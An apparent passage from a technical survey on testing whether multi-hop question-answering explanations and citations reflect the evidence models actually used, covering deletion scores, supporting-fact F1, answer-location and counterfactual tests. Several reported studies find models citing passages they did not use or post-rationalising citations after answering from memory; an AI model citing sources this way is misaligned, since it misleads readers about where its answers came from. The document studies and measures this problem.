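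Part of the difference between benchmarks may come from how much text Tao and colleagues deleted. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they deleted only the marked sentences from one article, so the rest of the paragraph stayed and may have contained the answer or a strong hint. On MuSiQue, they deleted the whole paragraph.

### Where a surviving answer comes from

A model can give the same answer after evidence is deleted for at least three reasons. It may recall the missing fact, or the answer itself, from its training. The remaining text may contain other evidence that the annotators did not mark. Or a surface cue may be enough, as when only one paragraph describes an animal. The BNR is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. The first problem calls for unfamiliar facts, the second for a more thorough search for duplicates, and the third for better distractors.

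The usual way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to ask it the question without any text. *Hi-Q* (2026), which proposes a way of searching for multi-hop evidence, reports that GPT-4o-mini did far worse without text than with retrieved text, especially on MuSiQue. It also notes that stronger models answer more questions from memory, so we can learn little about a strong model by checking a weak one.

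To measure what the supplied text contributes, an evaluator also needs to give models the same instructions with and without it. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes an initial finding that supplying correct facts made answers to three- and four-hop questions worse, but the prompt with the facts told models to use nothing else, while the prompt without them let models answer from memory. When both prompts used the strict instruction, F1 on three-hop questions was 0.04 without the facts and 0.31 with them (on a scale of 0 to 1). An evaluator who wants to know what a model remembers needs the prompt that allows answers from memory.

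Even if a model cannot answer a question without any text, part of the text may prompt it to recall the answer. In *IRB* (2026), which generates factual questions automatically, models sometimes answered well from documents other than the designated ones. Those documents may have contained the answer, or they may have given enough context for the models to deduce or recall it.

Another approach is to invent the facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions, with twelve questions each, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones under rules that kept the logic intact. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts, which the models would have given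 if they were simply reciting from memory. Familiar material seems to make reasoning easier in some less direct way, so replacing it does more than prevent recall.

None of these checks establishes whether a model used a fact that was in the text, which is what an explanation is about. Deleting the fact can show only that the model can answer without it. Someone who reads a date on a page and uses it might still answer correctly from memory if the page were missing. On these benchmarks, Tao and colleagues prompted only for the answer and did not offer the option of saying that the text is insufficient. This encourages a model to fall back on memory that it might otherwise have ignored. They acknowledge that BNR does not measure whether the model used a hop internally.

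A low BNR removes a reason for believing explanations that cite the supporting facts, which is that the model could not have answered correctly without using those facts. It does not prove that the explanations are false.

### Questions rebuilt so that every hop matters

Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with the aim of making every piece of evidence necessary. An example in their paper involves a manuscript by a man's son and the museum that displays it. The procedure has three main parts:

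- It replaces the people and things in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones. The man becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *Winter Letters* and the museum the Harbor Museum. The new facts go into the original passages, which otherwise stay as they were.
- It splits some facts in two. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
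- It adds complete competing paths. Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. A model that looks for any manuscript in a museum now finds two, and has to check who wrote which.

Automated checks and a review by language models removed faulty items before any deletion test, so the researchers did not select questions for a high BNR. Human annotators accepted 98 of 100 sampled items.

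The BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full text stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%. The rise was about as large among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so it does not come from comparing different sets of questions. About two thirds of the wrong answers were the endpoint of a competing path.

An experiment on 73 of the questions separates the contributions. The figures are again averages over the three models, in percent:

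| Version of the questions | Accuracy, full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With one type of competing path | 87.9 or 89.8 | 86.8 or 85.2 |
| With both types | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Part of the first rise is close to automatic, because a model has almost no way to produce an invented answer once the passage containing it is gone. On a two-hop question, this alone gives a BNR of about 50%. The competing paths make the earlier hops matter. This suggests that models still relied heavily on surface cues after recall had become impossible.

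This experiment also shows that a benchmark can become more diagnostic without becoming much harder. The invented names and split facts more than doubled the BNR but lowered accuracy by only two points. The adversarial sets suggest that a harder benchmark is not necessarily more diagnostic. FalseCoTQA is much harder than Plausible Distractors (63.8% accuracy against 87.8%), but its BNR is slightly lower. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions.

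Researchers often offer lower scores as evidence that a new benchmark tests real multi-hop reasoning. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) combine invented entities with false paths in *CRiT-QA*, much as Tao and colleagues do, and call it a diagnostic tool because models do substantially worse on it. GPT-4 scored 62.8 F1 on *CofCA*, a benchmark of counterfactual passages, compared with 82.3 on questions based on Wikipedia. Tighidet and colleagues object that the two scores come from different questions, which could explain the whole gap. Ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers can also lower scores. Deleting the evidence from questions that a model gets right is a better test, because it excludes questions that were merely too hard.

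The rebuilt questions consist of invented facts inserted into passages about something else, so they may not represent what people ask or the texts they ask about. Someone choosing a benchmark for explanations could instead keep natural questions, run the deletions on the model whose explanations are under study, and report results separately for the questions where every deletion changed the answer. On HotpotQA, that group would contain at most about one in six of the questions that these three models answered correctly.

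## Comparing an explanation with human-annotated supporting sentences

Researchers usually score an explanation on HotpotQA by comparing the sentences a model cites with the supporting facts a crowdworker marked. The comparison uses only the model's output and the existing annotations, so it takes almost no extra work. Yang and colleagues introduced it as a test of a model's explainability, and researchers still use their formulas.

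### Supporting-fact F1 and joint F1

Let C be the set of sentences that the model cites and S the set of supporting facts. The scores work like those for answers, with sentences in place of words:

- Precision is the share of the cited sentences that are supporting facts, |C ∩ S|/|C|.
- Recall is the share of the supporting facts that the model cites, |C ∩ S|/|S|.
- Supporting-fact F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

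Joint F1 adds the answer. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, then combines the products in the usual way:

P_joint = P_answer × P_facts

R_joint = R_answer × R_facts

Joint F1 = 2 × P_joint × R_joint/(P_joint + R_joint)

If either the answer or the explanation scores zero on a question, their combined score for that question is also zero. The final score is the average over all questions, and HotpotQA's public leaderboard ranks systems by it.

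Joint F1 is not the product of the two F1 scores, as Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) point out in *XHotpotQA*, a version of HotpotQA that mixes 24 languages. Suppose a model's answer has precision 1 and recall 1/2, like "monsoon trough" earlier, and the question has two supporting facts:

| The model cites | Precision (facts) | Recall (facts) | F1 (facts) | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
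| Both supporting facts and two other sentences | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| One supporting fact and nothing else | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.4 |

The product of the F1 scores is 0.44 in both rows. Joint F1 is lower in the second row because both the answer and the citations are incomplete.

People do not get perfect scores either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer 1,000 of the questions and mark the supporting facts, then scored the original worker against the closest of these new responses. The original workers reached 91.4 F1 on answers but 82.6 on joint F1, and they matched a reference exactly on both the answer and the supporting facts for only 52.3% of questions. Workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, perhaps because the choice of sentences is more subjective. Some annotations are also wrong, such as one Barati and colleagues found that points to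 sentence 902 of a paragraph that has no such sentence.

### Half marks for the Ghanzi explanation

The answer in the Ghanzi output is correct, so its precision and recall are both 1. The system cited one of the two supporting facts and one other sentence, so precision and recall for the facts are both 1/2. Joint F1 is therefore 0.5, although the explanation lacks the only sentence that contains the answer. If the system had cited the Kalahari sentence instead of the one about the town, the score would have been the same, but the reader could have found the answer, 900,000 km², in the explanation.

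Schuff and colleagues argued in 2020 that a helpful explanation should contain everything the model used to reach its answer and nothing else. Recall and precision look like measures of these two requirements, but they use the annotator's evidence in place of the model's. The substitution causes three problems:

- Facts used but not cited. Recall drops when a supporting fact is missing, whether or not the model used it. If the model relied on a sentence that nobody marked and failed to cite it, recall does not drop at all.
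- Facts cited but not used. Some citations that Schuff and colleagues examined did not even mention anything named in the question. Precision penalises these, but a model that cites a supporting fact without having used it gets full credit.
- Correct explanations of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "117,910 km²" and cites only the sentence that gives this as the area of Ghanzi. A reader can see at once that the model confused the town with the desert. This is just what an explanation is for, but its supporting-fact F1 is 0.

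Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer but cites the two annotated sentences. Its supporting-fact F1 is 1, although one of those sentences contradicts the answer. The answer's token F1 is 0.5 because one of its two words, "km²", matches the correct answer, so joint F1 is also 0.5. The real output received the same joint F1 with a correct answer.

Training can encourage this mismatch. Schuff and colleagues note that the usual objective trains a model to select the annotated sentences even when it gives a wrong answer that those sentences don't explain.

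### Checking whether the answer is inside the explanation

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that need no annotations. One tracks how answers change when the evaluator removes facts. The other, the answer-location score (LocA), depends on whether the model copied its answer from a sentence that it cites. If A is the number of answers, I the number located inside the cited sentences and O the number located outside them, then

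LocA = (I/A)/(1 + O/A) = I/(A + O)

For an existing HotpotQA system, 67.48% of answers were inside the explanation and 11.55% were outside it. With A set to 100, the score is 67.48/111.55, or 60.49%, which matches the published score. The two percentages do not add up to 100 because a system can also copy answers from article titles, which never count as supporting facts. The score is not a percentage of answers, because it penalises answers outside the explanation twice, since they are missing from I and also increase O. Answers from titles are only missing from I.

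The researchers also modified the system in two ways. One version hides from the answering component every sentence that the model did not select as relevant. Another adds a training penalty for bad combinations, such as a wrong answer with the annotated explanation. All figures are in percent:

| System | Joint F1 | Precision (facts) | Recall (facts) | Answers inside | Answers outside | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
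| Original | 52.51 | 78.01 | 85.26 | 67.48 | 11.55 | 60.49 |
| Unselected sentences hidden | 50.71 | 78.84 | 85.45 | 71.68 | 1.53 | 70.60 |
| Training penalty | 49.66 | 66.79 | 93.26 | 72.60 | 6.89 | 67.92 |
| Both | 48.99 | 70.09 | 92.03 | 76.32 | 1.01 | 75.56 |

Every modification raised LocA but lowered joint F1, the leaderboard score, so anyone choosing a system by that score would have picked the one whose explanations most often omitted the answer.

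But a model can inflate LocA by citing more sentences, because a longer explanation is more likely to contain the answer. A model that cited the whole passage would have no answers outside its explanation. With the training penalty, precision fell by 11 points as recall rose, which suggests that the model was citing more sentences. LocA should therefore be reported with the explanations' length or precision.

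It also ignores every hop except the last, so an explanation that cites only the Kalahari's area gets full credit.

More fundamentally, an answer can be inside a cited sentence that the model did not use. A model that learned the Kalahari's area in training can find the figure in the passage, copy it and cite the sentence around it. The problem gets worse when the evaluator doesn't know where the model copied its answer from. Schuff and colleagues lacked this information in their later study of leaderboard systems, so they searched the cited sentences for the answer's text. This makes LocA usable for models that write their answers freely, but a sentence can contain the right words without supporting the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife.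 *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) warns that searching for the answer's text overstates how often retrieved passages contain the fact needed for a hop.

### Valid explanations that the annotators did not write

Supporting-fact F1 assumes there is one right set of sentences. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of how much this matters, and it uses school science questions. One question asks what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The annotated explanation uses facts about plants, roots and the removal of an inhibitor. A model instead produced the facts that tree roots decrease erosion and that clearing a forest means cutting down trees. This is a good explanation, but it scores zero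 because it has no fact in common with the annotated one.

The benchmark, WorldTree V2, has about 4,400 questions and 9,000 facts, and the average explanation combines six facts. Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million judgements. Jansen and colleagues therefore used two language models to shortlist facts for each question, added any annotated facts that were missing, and had two experienced science teachers rate each fact on the list from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core).

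The teachers considered 98.5% of the annotated facts relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts that the annotation did not include, about 18 per question. They rated more than half of these as important or core. The judgements were hard to make, and the two teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The teachers mostly disagreed by a single point, often over how much detail an explanation needs.

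Relevant facts do not necessarily add up to an explanation, so Jansen and colleagues also assessed the full output of three models on 50 questions by hand. Relevance is the share of facts in an explanation that bear on the question. An explanation counts as complete in the automatic scoring if it contains every annotated fact that the teachers rated important or core, and in the manual scoring if a person finds no significant gap in the reasoning. The figures are in percent:

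| Model | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Complete, automatic | Complete, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates the facts as text | 53 | 82 | 10 | 44 |
| Ranks the facts and takes the top eight | 72 | 93 | 36 | 72 |
| Fills in hand-made templates | 74 | 79 | 21 | 44 |

The manual scores for completeness were at least twice the automatic ones. The template model gave complete explanations twice as often as the text generator by the automatic scores, but equally often by the manual scores. The sample is small, and one of the researchers made the initial judgements, although a teacher agreed with 89% of those on completeness.

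The effect is probably smaller on HotpotQA, where explanations are shorter and come from ten paragraphs instead of thousands of overlapping facts. But it still occurs with short explanations. Jansen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jhamtani and Clark, in which crowdworkers rated ten candidate two-fact explanations for each science question and accepted an average of 2.6.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which includes experiments on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, describes a check closer to extractive question answering. Reviewers took outputs that had the correct answer but different evidence from the annotation, and looked for a complete chain of support in the passages the system had seen. They found valid chains that the annotation lacked. The paper concludes that a gap of a point or two between systems on joint exact match partly reflects what the annotators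 happened to mark.

Counting valid alternative chains does not always change how systems rank. *ConRAG* also reports that such chains are common, but its ranking stayed the same when they were counted. This is expected when the systems find alternatives about equally often. Jansen and colleagues compared three very different kinds of model, so scoring against a single reference could more easily favour one of them.

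### Annotating facts instead of whole sentences

A sentence can also be too large a unit. In the question about Mother Love Bone, one supporting fact states that *Return to Olympus* is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun. The reader needs to know that Malfunkshun is a band, but the album is irrelevant. A model that cites this sentence gets full credit, whichever part it used.

Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, replaced the supporting sentences with derivations, which are lists of steps that each relate two things, such as "Malfunkshun – is – a rock band". Crowdworkers wrote three derivations for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions. Other workers then checked more than 7,000 of these derivations, seeing only the question and the derivation. For 95.2% of them, a majority said they could answer the question. This is evidence that the derivations are sufficient for a human reader.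 HotpotQA's supporting-sentence annotations do not provide such evidence.

To score a model's derivation, a program does the following:

1. It pairs the model's steps with the steps of a reference, using each step at most once.
2. It gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, based on how many characters one would have to change to turn one phrase into the other.
3. It picks the pairing with the highest total. In one of Inoue and colleagues' examples, a model gives three steps, the reference has five, and the best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9.
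4. It divides the total by the number of steps on each side. Precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63 and recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38, so F1 is about 0.48.
5. It repeats this for the other references and keeps the best match.

Adding references raised the scores of derivations by qualified workers from 69.0 F1 with one reference to 73.2 with two and 75.6 with three. Even with three, the derivations fell about a quarter short of a perfect score, largely because the same relation can be worded in many ways.

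Comparing characters is a crude solution to this. If similarity is one minus the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer phrase, "is the father of" and "is the mother of" score 0.88, while "is in" and "is located in" score only 0.38, although the second pair is closer in meaning. A simple program that took the main verb and the phrase after it from each supporting fact, without using the question, scored 55.4 on R4C, so a middling score is weak evidence that a model can explain its answers.

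2WikiMultiHopQA avoids most of the variation in wording by taking its relations from Wikidata. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. Its annotation has two triples, stating that the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. A model has to produce the answer, the supporting facts and the triples, and joint F1 is calculated from the product of the three precisions and the product of the three recalls.

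The baseline model scored 65.3 F1 on supporting facts but only 14.9 on triples, and its joint F1 was 5.4. It could often pick out the right sentences but not state the relations that made them relevant, and sentence-level scores cannot reveal this failure. On a sample of 100 questions, humans averaged 92.6 on supporting facts and 75.6 on triples. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* attributes the lower human score on triples mainly to people who have several names in Wikidata, because the annotation accepts only one.

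The structured annotation also introduces errors. A program chose each supporting fact by finding the first sentence that mentions the right person or thing. For the triple stating that Hrant Dink was Rakel Dink's spouse, it chose a sentence that describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation but does not mention their marriage. In a manual check, 8 of 100 examples had this kind of mismatch.

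### Correct evidence and used evidence

Better annotation can make these scores more accurate, but only as measures of whether the evidence is right for the question. Inoue and colleagues go too far when they describe their benchmark as a test of a system's internal reasoning, as does the paper on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it presents its triples as showing how a decision is made. The triples set out the logic of the question, and a model could learn to produce them without using them to find its answer.

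The same limit applies to citations of whole documents, but *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) observes that most citation evaluations test only whether the cited passage supports the claim. Matching sentence labels is an even weaker test. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) acknowledges that its recall score counts matching labels and does not measure whether the cited evidence entails the answer.

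Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In Barati and colleagues' best system, answer F1 was 51.6 and joint F1 was 40.5. They list valid alternative evidence, the size of the annotated units, remembered facts and unsupported guesses as possible reasons for the gap, and note that distinguishing them would require examining individual outputs. An evaluator can start by separating right answers from wrong ones. When the answer is right, a person can check whether the cited sentences support it by another route. When it is wrong, the annotated sentences are the wrong standard, and it is more useful to check whether the cited text shows where the answer came from.

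## Removing or isolating the cited evidence

An evaluator who wants to know where an answer came from has to change the input and run the model again. The simplest changes are to delete the cited text or delete everything else.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, defined the scores that most later work uses. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer after reading the text x, and let r be the cited part of x:

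Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because the score measures how much confidence the model loses when it reads only the cited text. Both scores can be computed without human annotations, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

The Ghanzi output, which cited the town's location and area but not the Kalahari's area, shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the ten paragraphs also give the area of another desert, and that the probabilities (which are invented) are as follows:

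| Text supplied with the question | Probability of "900,000 km²" |
|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | 0.90 |
| Everything except the two cited sentences | 0.30 |
| Only the two cited sentences | 0 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.60, which is good, because the model can't identify which desert's area to give without the sentence about the town. But sufficiency is 0.90, the worst possible value here, because an extractive model can't copy an answer that isn't in the text.

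Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree on multi-hop questions. If a model needs every hop, deleting any one of them breaks its reasoning, so an explanation that cites one hop and omits the rest can still get high comprehensiveness, even though DeYoung and colleagues meant that score to measure whether an explanation includes everything the model needed. Sufficiency is the better test for a missing hop.

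To score word attributions, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also score words at random for comparison. One of their datasets, MultiRC, has questions that depend on several sentences of a passage:

| How the words were scored | Agreement with human annotations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
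| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| At random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention scores are the weights that the network itself uses to combine words. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed best with the human annotations, but its comprehensiveness was barely better than random. LIME agreed least of the three and did best on both deletion scores. (Its negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with only the top words than with the whole passage.)

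LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it estimates importance by perturbing the text, which is also how the test works. A method can also optimise the scores directly. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried random sets of words and kept whichever set scored best. With the same amount of computation, this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A good score therefore shows that the model responds to the chosen words in the expected way when the rest of the text is missing, but not that it relied on those words when given the whole passage.

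### The fact-removal score

Schuff and colleagues' second score, introduced in 2020 alongside LocA, counts changed answers instead of changes in probability. The evaluator removes up to k of the sentences that the model selected as its explanation, starting with those it rated most relevant, and runs the model again. The share of answers that change is c_rel(k). The evaluator then does the same with sentences that the model did not select, which gives c_irr(k). The score is

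FARM(k) = c_rel(k)/(1 + c_irr(k))

For the HotpotQA system that Schuff and colleagues started from, removing up to four selected sentences changed 77.06% of answers, and removing up to four unselected sentences changed 16.39%. The published score, about 66.2%, is the first fraction divided by one plus the second (0.7706/1.1639).

The formula only lightly penalises changes caused by unselected sentences. A model whose answer changed after any deletion would have c_rel = c_irr = 1 and still score 50%. A model that selected every sentence would have no unselected ones to remove, so its c_irr would be 0. Reporting the two rates separately, along with the length of the explanations, is more informative.

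### Models that answer only from selected sentences

A designer can try to prevent the model from using any sentences other than those it cites, instead of testing whether it used the cited ones. One version of Schuff and colleagues' system does this by setting the internal representations of unselected sentences to zero before the answering component receives them. The fact-removal score rose to 75.5%, while answer F1 fell from 63.8 to 60.0.

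Deleting the discarded sentences still changed 13.9% of answers, compared with 16.4% for the original system, so those sentences had some influence. There are two likely reasons. The network processes the whole context before it discards anything, and its early layers mix information between sentences, so the representation of a kept sentence can contain information from a discarded one. The selection step also processes every sentence, so deleting some can change which others it selects.

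In a stricter design, one network selects sentences and a second network receives only those sentences. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as faithful by construction because we know exactly which text the second network received, so they don't report deletion scores for them. They add in a footnote that this assumes the two networks are independent. If the networks are trained together, the first could in principle learn to encode its own answer in its choice of sentences.

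The loss of accuracy varies by dataset. On MultiRC, a two-stage model scored 0.633 F1, against 0.655 for a model that read the full input. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the two-stage model scored 0.733, against 0.960 for the model that read the full input.

Even complete independence does not explain how the first network selected sentences from the ten paragraphs. On the Ghanzi question, it might select the sentence about the Kalahari because it gives a desert's area, and add the sentence about Ghanzi because it shares a word with the question. The second network would then read only these two sentences and copy the only desert area in them. A reader would wrongly conclude that the system had followed the link from the town to the desert.

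Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect. Their example is people who expect to see the information behind a decision but instead see information selected after the model had decided. When a model is restricted to selected sentences, the evaluator therefore also needs to alter the discarded text to see what the selection depends on.

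### When the shortened text is unlike the training data

A model that learned from complete passages may fail on a fragment because it has never seen one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in an image classifier. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

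Their remedy, remove and retrain, is to delete the inputs that each attribution method ranks highest from every training and test example, train new networks on what is left, and measure the loss of accuracy. They tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until the deletions reached the informative inputs.

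However, the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. If several inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The procedure also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether one particular explanation is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the scores related to how blurry the attributions are.

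Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the model for missing words during training. They add a second copy of each example that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points but made the models much less sensitive to missing words, by up to 22.9 points of accuracy. The evaluator can then test individual explanations of the model actually in use.

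They argue for this with a simple case. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator explains its outputs by replacing the word with a blank marker. The model has never seen the marker, so its response to it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Every explanation then compares the model's response to the real word with that arbitrary response.

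The preparation changes the scores considerably. On MultiRC, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 39.8 to 28.6 (on a scale of 100), and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, it fell from 52.0 to 36.3. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring the ordinary models just because they look easier to explain. Unfamiliar fragments more readily push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1, so good scores are easier to get.

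When such training isn't possible, the way the evaluator removes words matters. In their tests, replacing words with the blank marker or blocking the network's attention to them disrupted ordinary models the least. Deleting words or setting their representations to zero was often more disruptive.

For multi-hop questions, I would hesitate to copy this method exactly. Keeping the original label on a fragment rewards the model for answering correctly when a hop is missing, which is the shortcut the evaluator hopes to detect. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead train a HotpotQA model not to be confident on passages that contain the answer but lack some of the evidence for it. The model gets used to incomplete text while learning to treat it as incomplete.

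Lee and colleagues combine removal and isolation to find evidence without human annotations. Starting from the sentence that contains the answer, they repeatedly add the sentence that most raises the model's confidence when kept and lowers it when removed. The selected sentences agreed with HotpotQA's supporting facts at 69.4 F1, compared with 54.1 when the researchers considered only the effect of adding sentences.

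The same procedure scored only 56.8 on a model trained to answer from single paragraphs. Lee and colleagues conclude that a biased model yields less accurate evidence. But if that model did skip hops, a faithful explanation of its answers should differ from the annotations, so the lower score could mean that the procedure worked.

### When the answer survives, or changes for the wrong reason

When the text repeats a cited fact, comprehensiveness can be close to 0 while sufficiency is excellent. The evaluator should look for other statements of the fact, including paraphrases and titles, and delete them along with the cited one. Deleting progressively larger groups can also help, because a sudden fall in confidence may mark the removal of the last copy.

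A model that learned the Kalahari's area in training produces the same pattern of scores. Replacing the fact is a better way than deleting it to find out whether the model relied on memory or on the passage. If every mention of 900,000 becomes 700,000, a model that relies on the passage should change its answer to the new figure, while one that relies on memory should keep the old one. Deletion gives the models no other figure to report, so both may answer "900,000 km²".

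The opposite error is to attribute a change to the removal of the cited sentences when any deletion would have caused it. The matched controls used with the Behavioral Necessity Rate address this, and c_irr does so more roughly. Deletion also moves the text that follows, and Ye and colleagues' model often changed its answer when they only shuffled the paragraphs. Replacing the deleted sentences with neutral filler of the same length would keep the remaining text in place, but the filler could be unfamiliar to the model.

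### Whether a cited passage supported the answer or produced it

Many language models now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from passages found by a search, and cite a passage after each statement. A citation can imply that the passage supports the statement and that the model got the statement from the passage. People can check the first claim by reading the passage, but checking the second requires an experiment because it is a claim about what caused the model's output.

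"Faithfulness" often refers to whether the cited evidence supports the answer, which is easy to confuse with whether the model used that evidence. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer multi-hop questions with a plan, a list of cited documents and written reasoning. Its faithfulness score on MuSiQue rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. Another language model assigned this score by judging whether the parts were consistent and the cited documents supported the claims. Consistency and support help a reader check the answer, but a model could score just as well by remembering the answer and then writing a consistent argument for it.

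*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* defines a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition is stricter than the usual one. It is also less convenient for debugging, because a citation of the Champ Bowl sentence would not count as faithful even though that sentence caused the wrong answer "Jeff Dean".

The paper uses the term "post-rationalisation" to mean that a model chooses an answer first and then looks for a passage to cite. To detect this, the researchers took short phrases from the cited statements of Command R+, a model built for RAG, and appended them to other documents. When they added a phrase to a relevant document that the model had not cited, the model cited that document 57% of the time, compared with 12% for random documents.

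*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, planting four words each time. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. With the words "Heath Ledger plays the" added to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the planted words, compared with only 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from this model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better.

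The planting test shows that wording can determine where a citation points. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and chosen the citation separately. The paper also concedes that the planted words really are in the new passage, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages.

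Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answers themselves by changing the facts. They gave six open models 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and proceeded as follows:

1. Find a value, usually a date, that occurs in both the model's answer and the passages. Skip the case if the value is also in the question.
2. Replace it in all the passages, including their titles, with a false value. By default, a false date was 18 to 40 years away from the true one.
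3. Ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, count it as coming from memory.
4. Discard the case if the answer contains neither value. When an answer contains both, count it as coming from the passages if the model reports the false value while objecting to it.

The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7%. The two smallest models cited passages far less often than the other four, for which the results were:

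| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

The presence of a citation therefore told a reader almost nothing about whether the claim came from the passages.

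The rates depend on the replacement. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years away and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may have used the original passage and still reject an absurd edit, so the test partly measures resistance to false information. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the edited date but flagged it as wrong.

An early version of the experiment changed values in the passages but not in their titles, so a passage about an event in 2029 might still be headed "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles too, and excluding values that occurred in the question, roughly halved the measured rates.

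Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the claims from memory without editing the passages. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspect than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measuring how much a claim's probability falls when one passage is removed gave 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B.

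An automatic check of whether the passages support the claim also did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problem, arguing that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, which support the answer whether the model read it or remembered it, but it can't explain their own result, because the edits had removed the true value from every passage. A competent checker should have noticed that a passage saying 2029 doesn't support a claim about 2016, so the result is better evidence of a weak checker than of a limit on all checks of support.

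Comparing the model's output at the disputed word with and without the passages gave the best signal, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this comparison mostly measures what the model had already learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet in 191 of those cases its output matched the edited passage when the passages were included.

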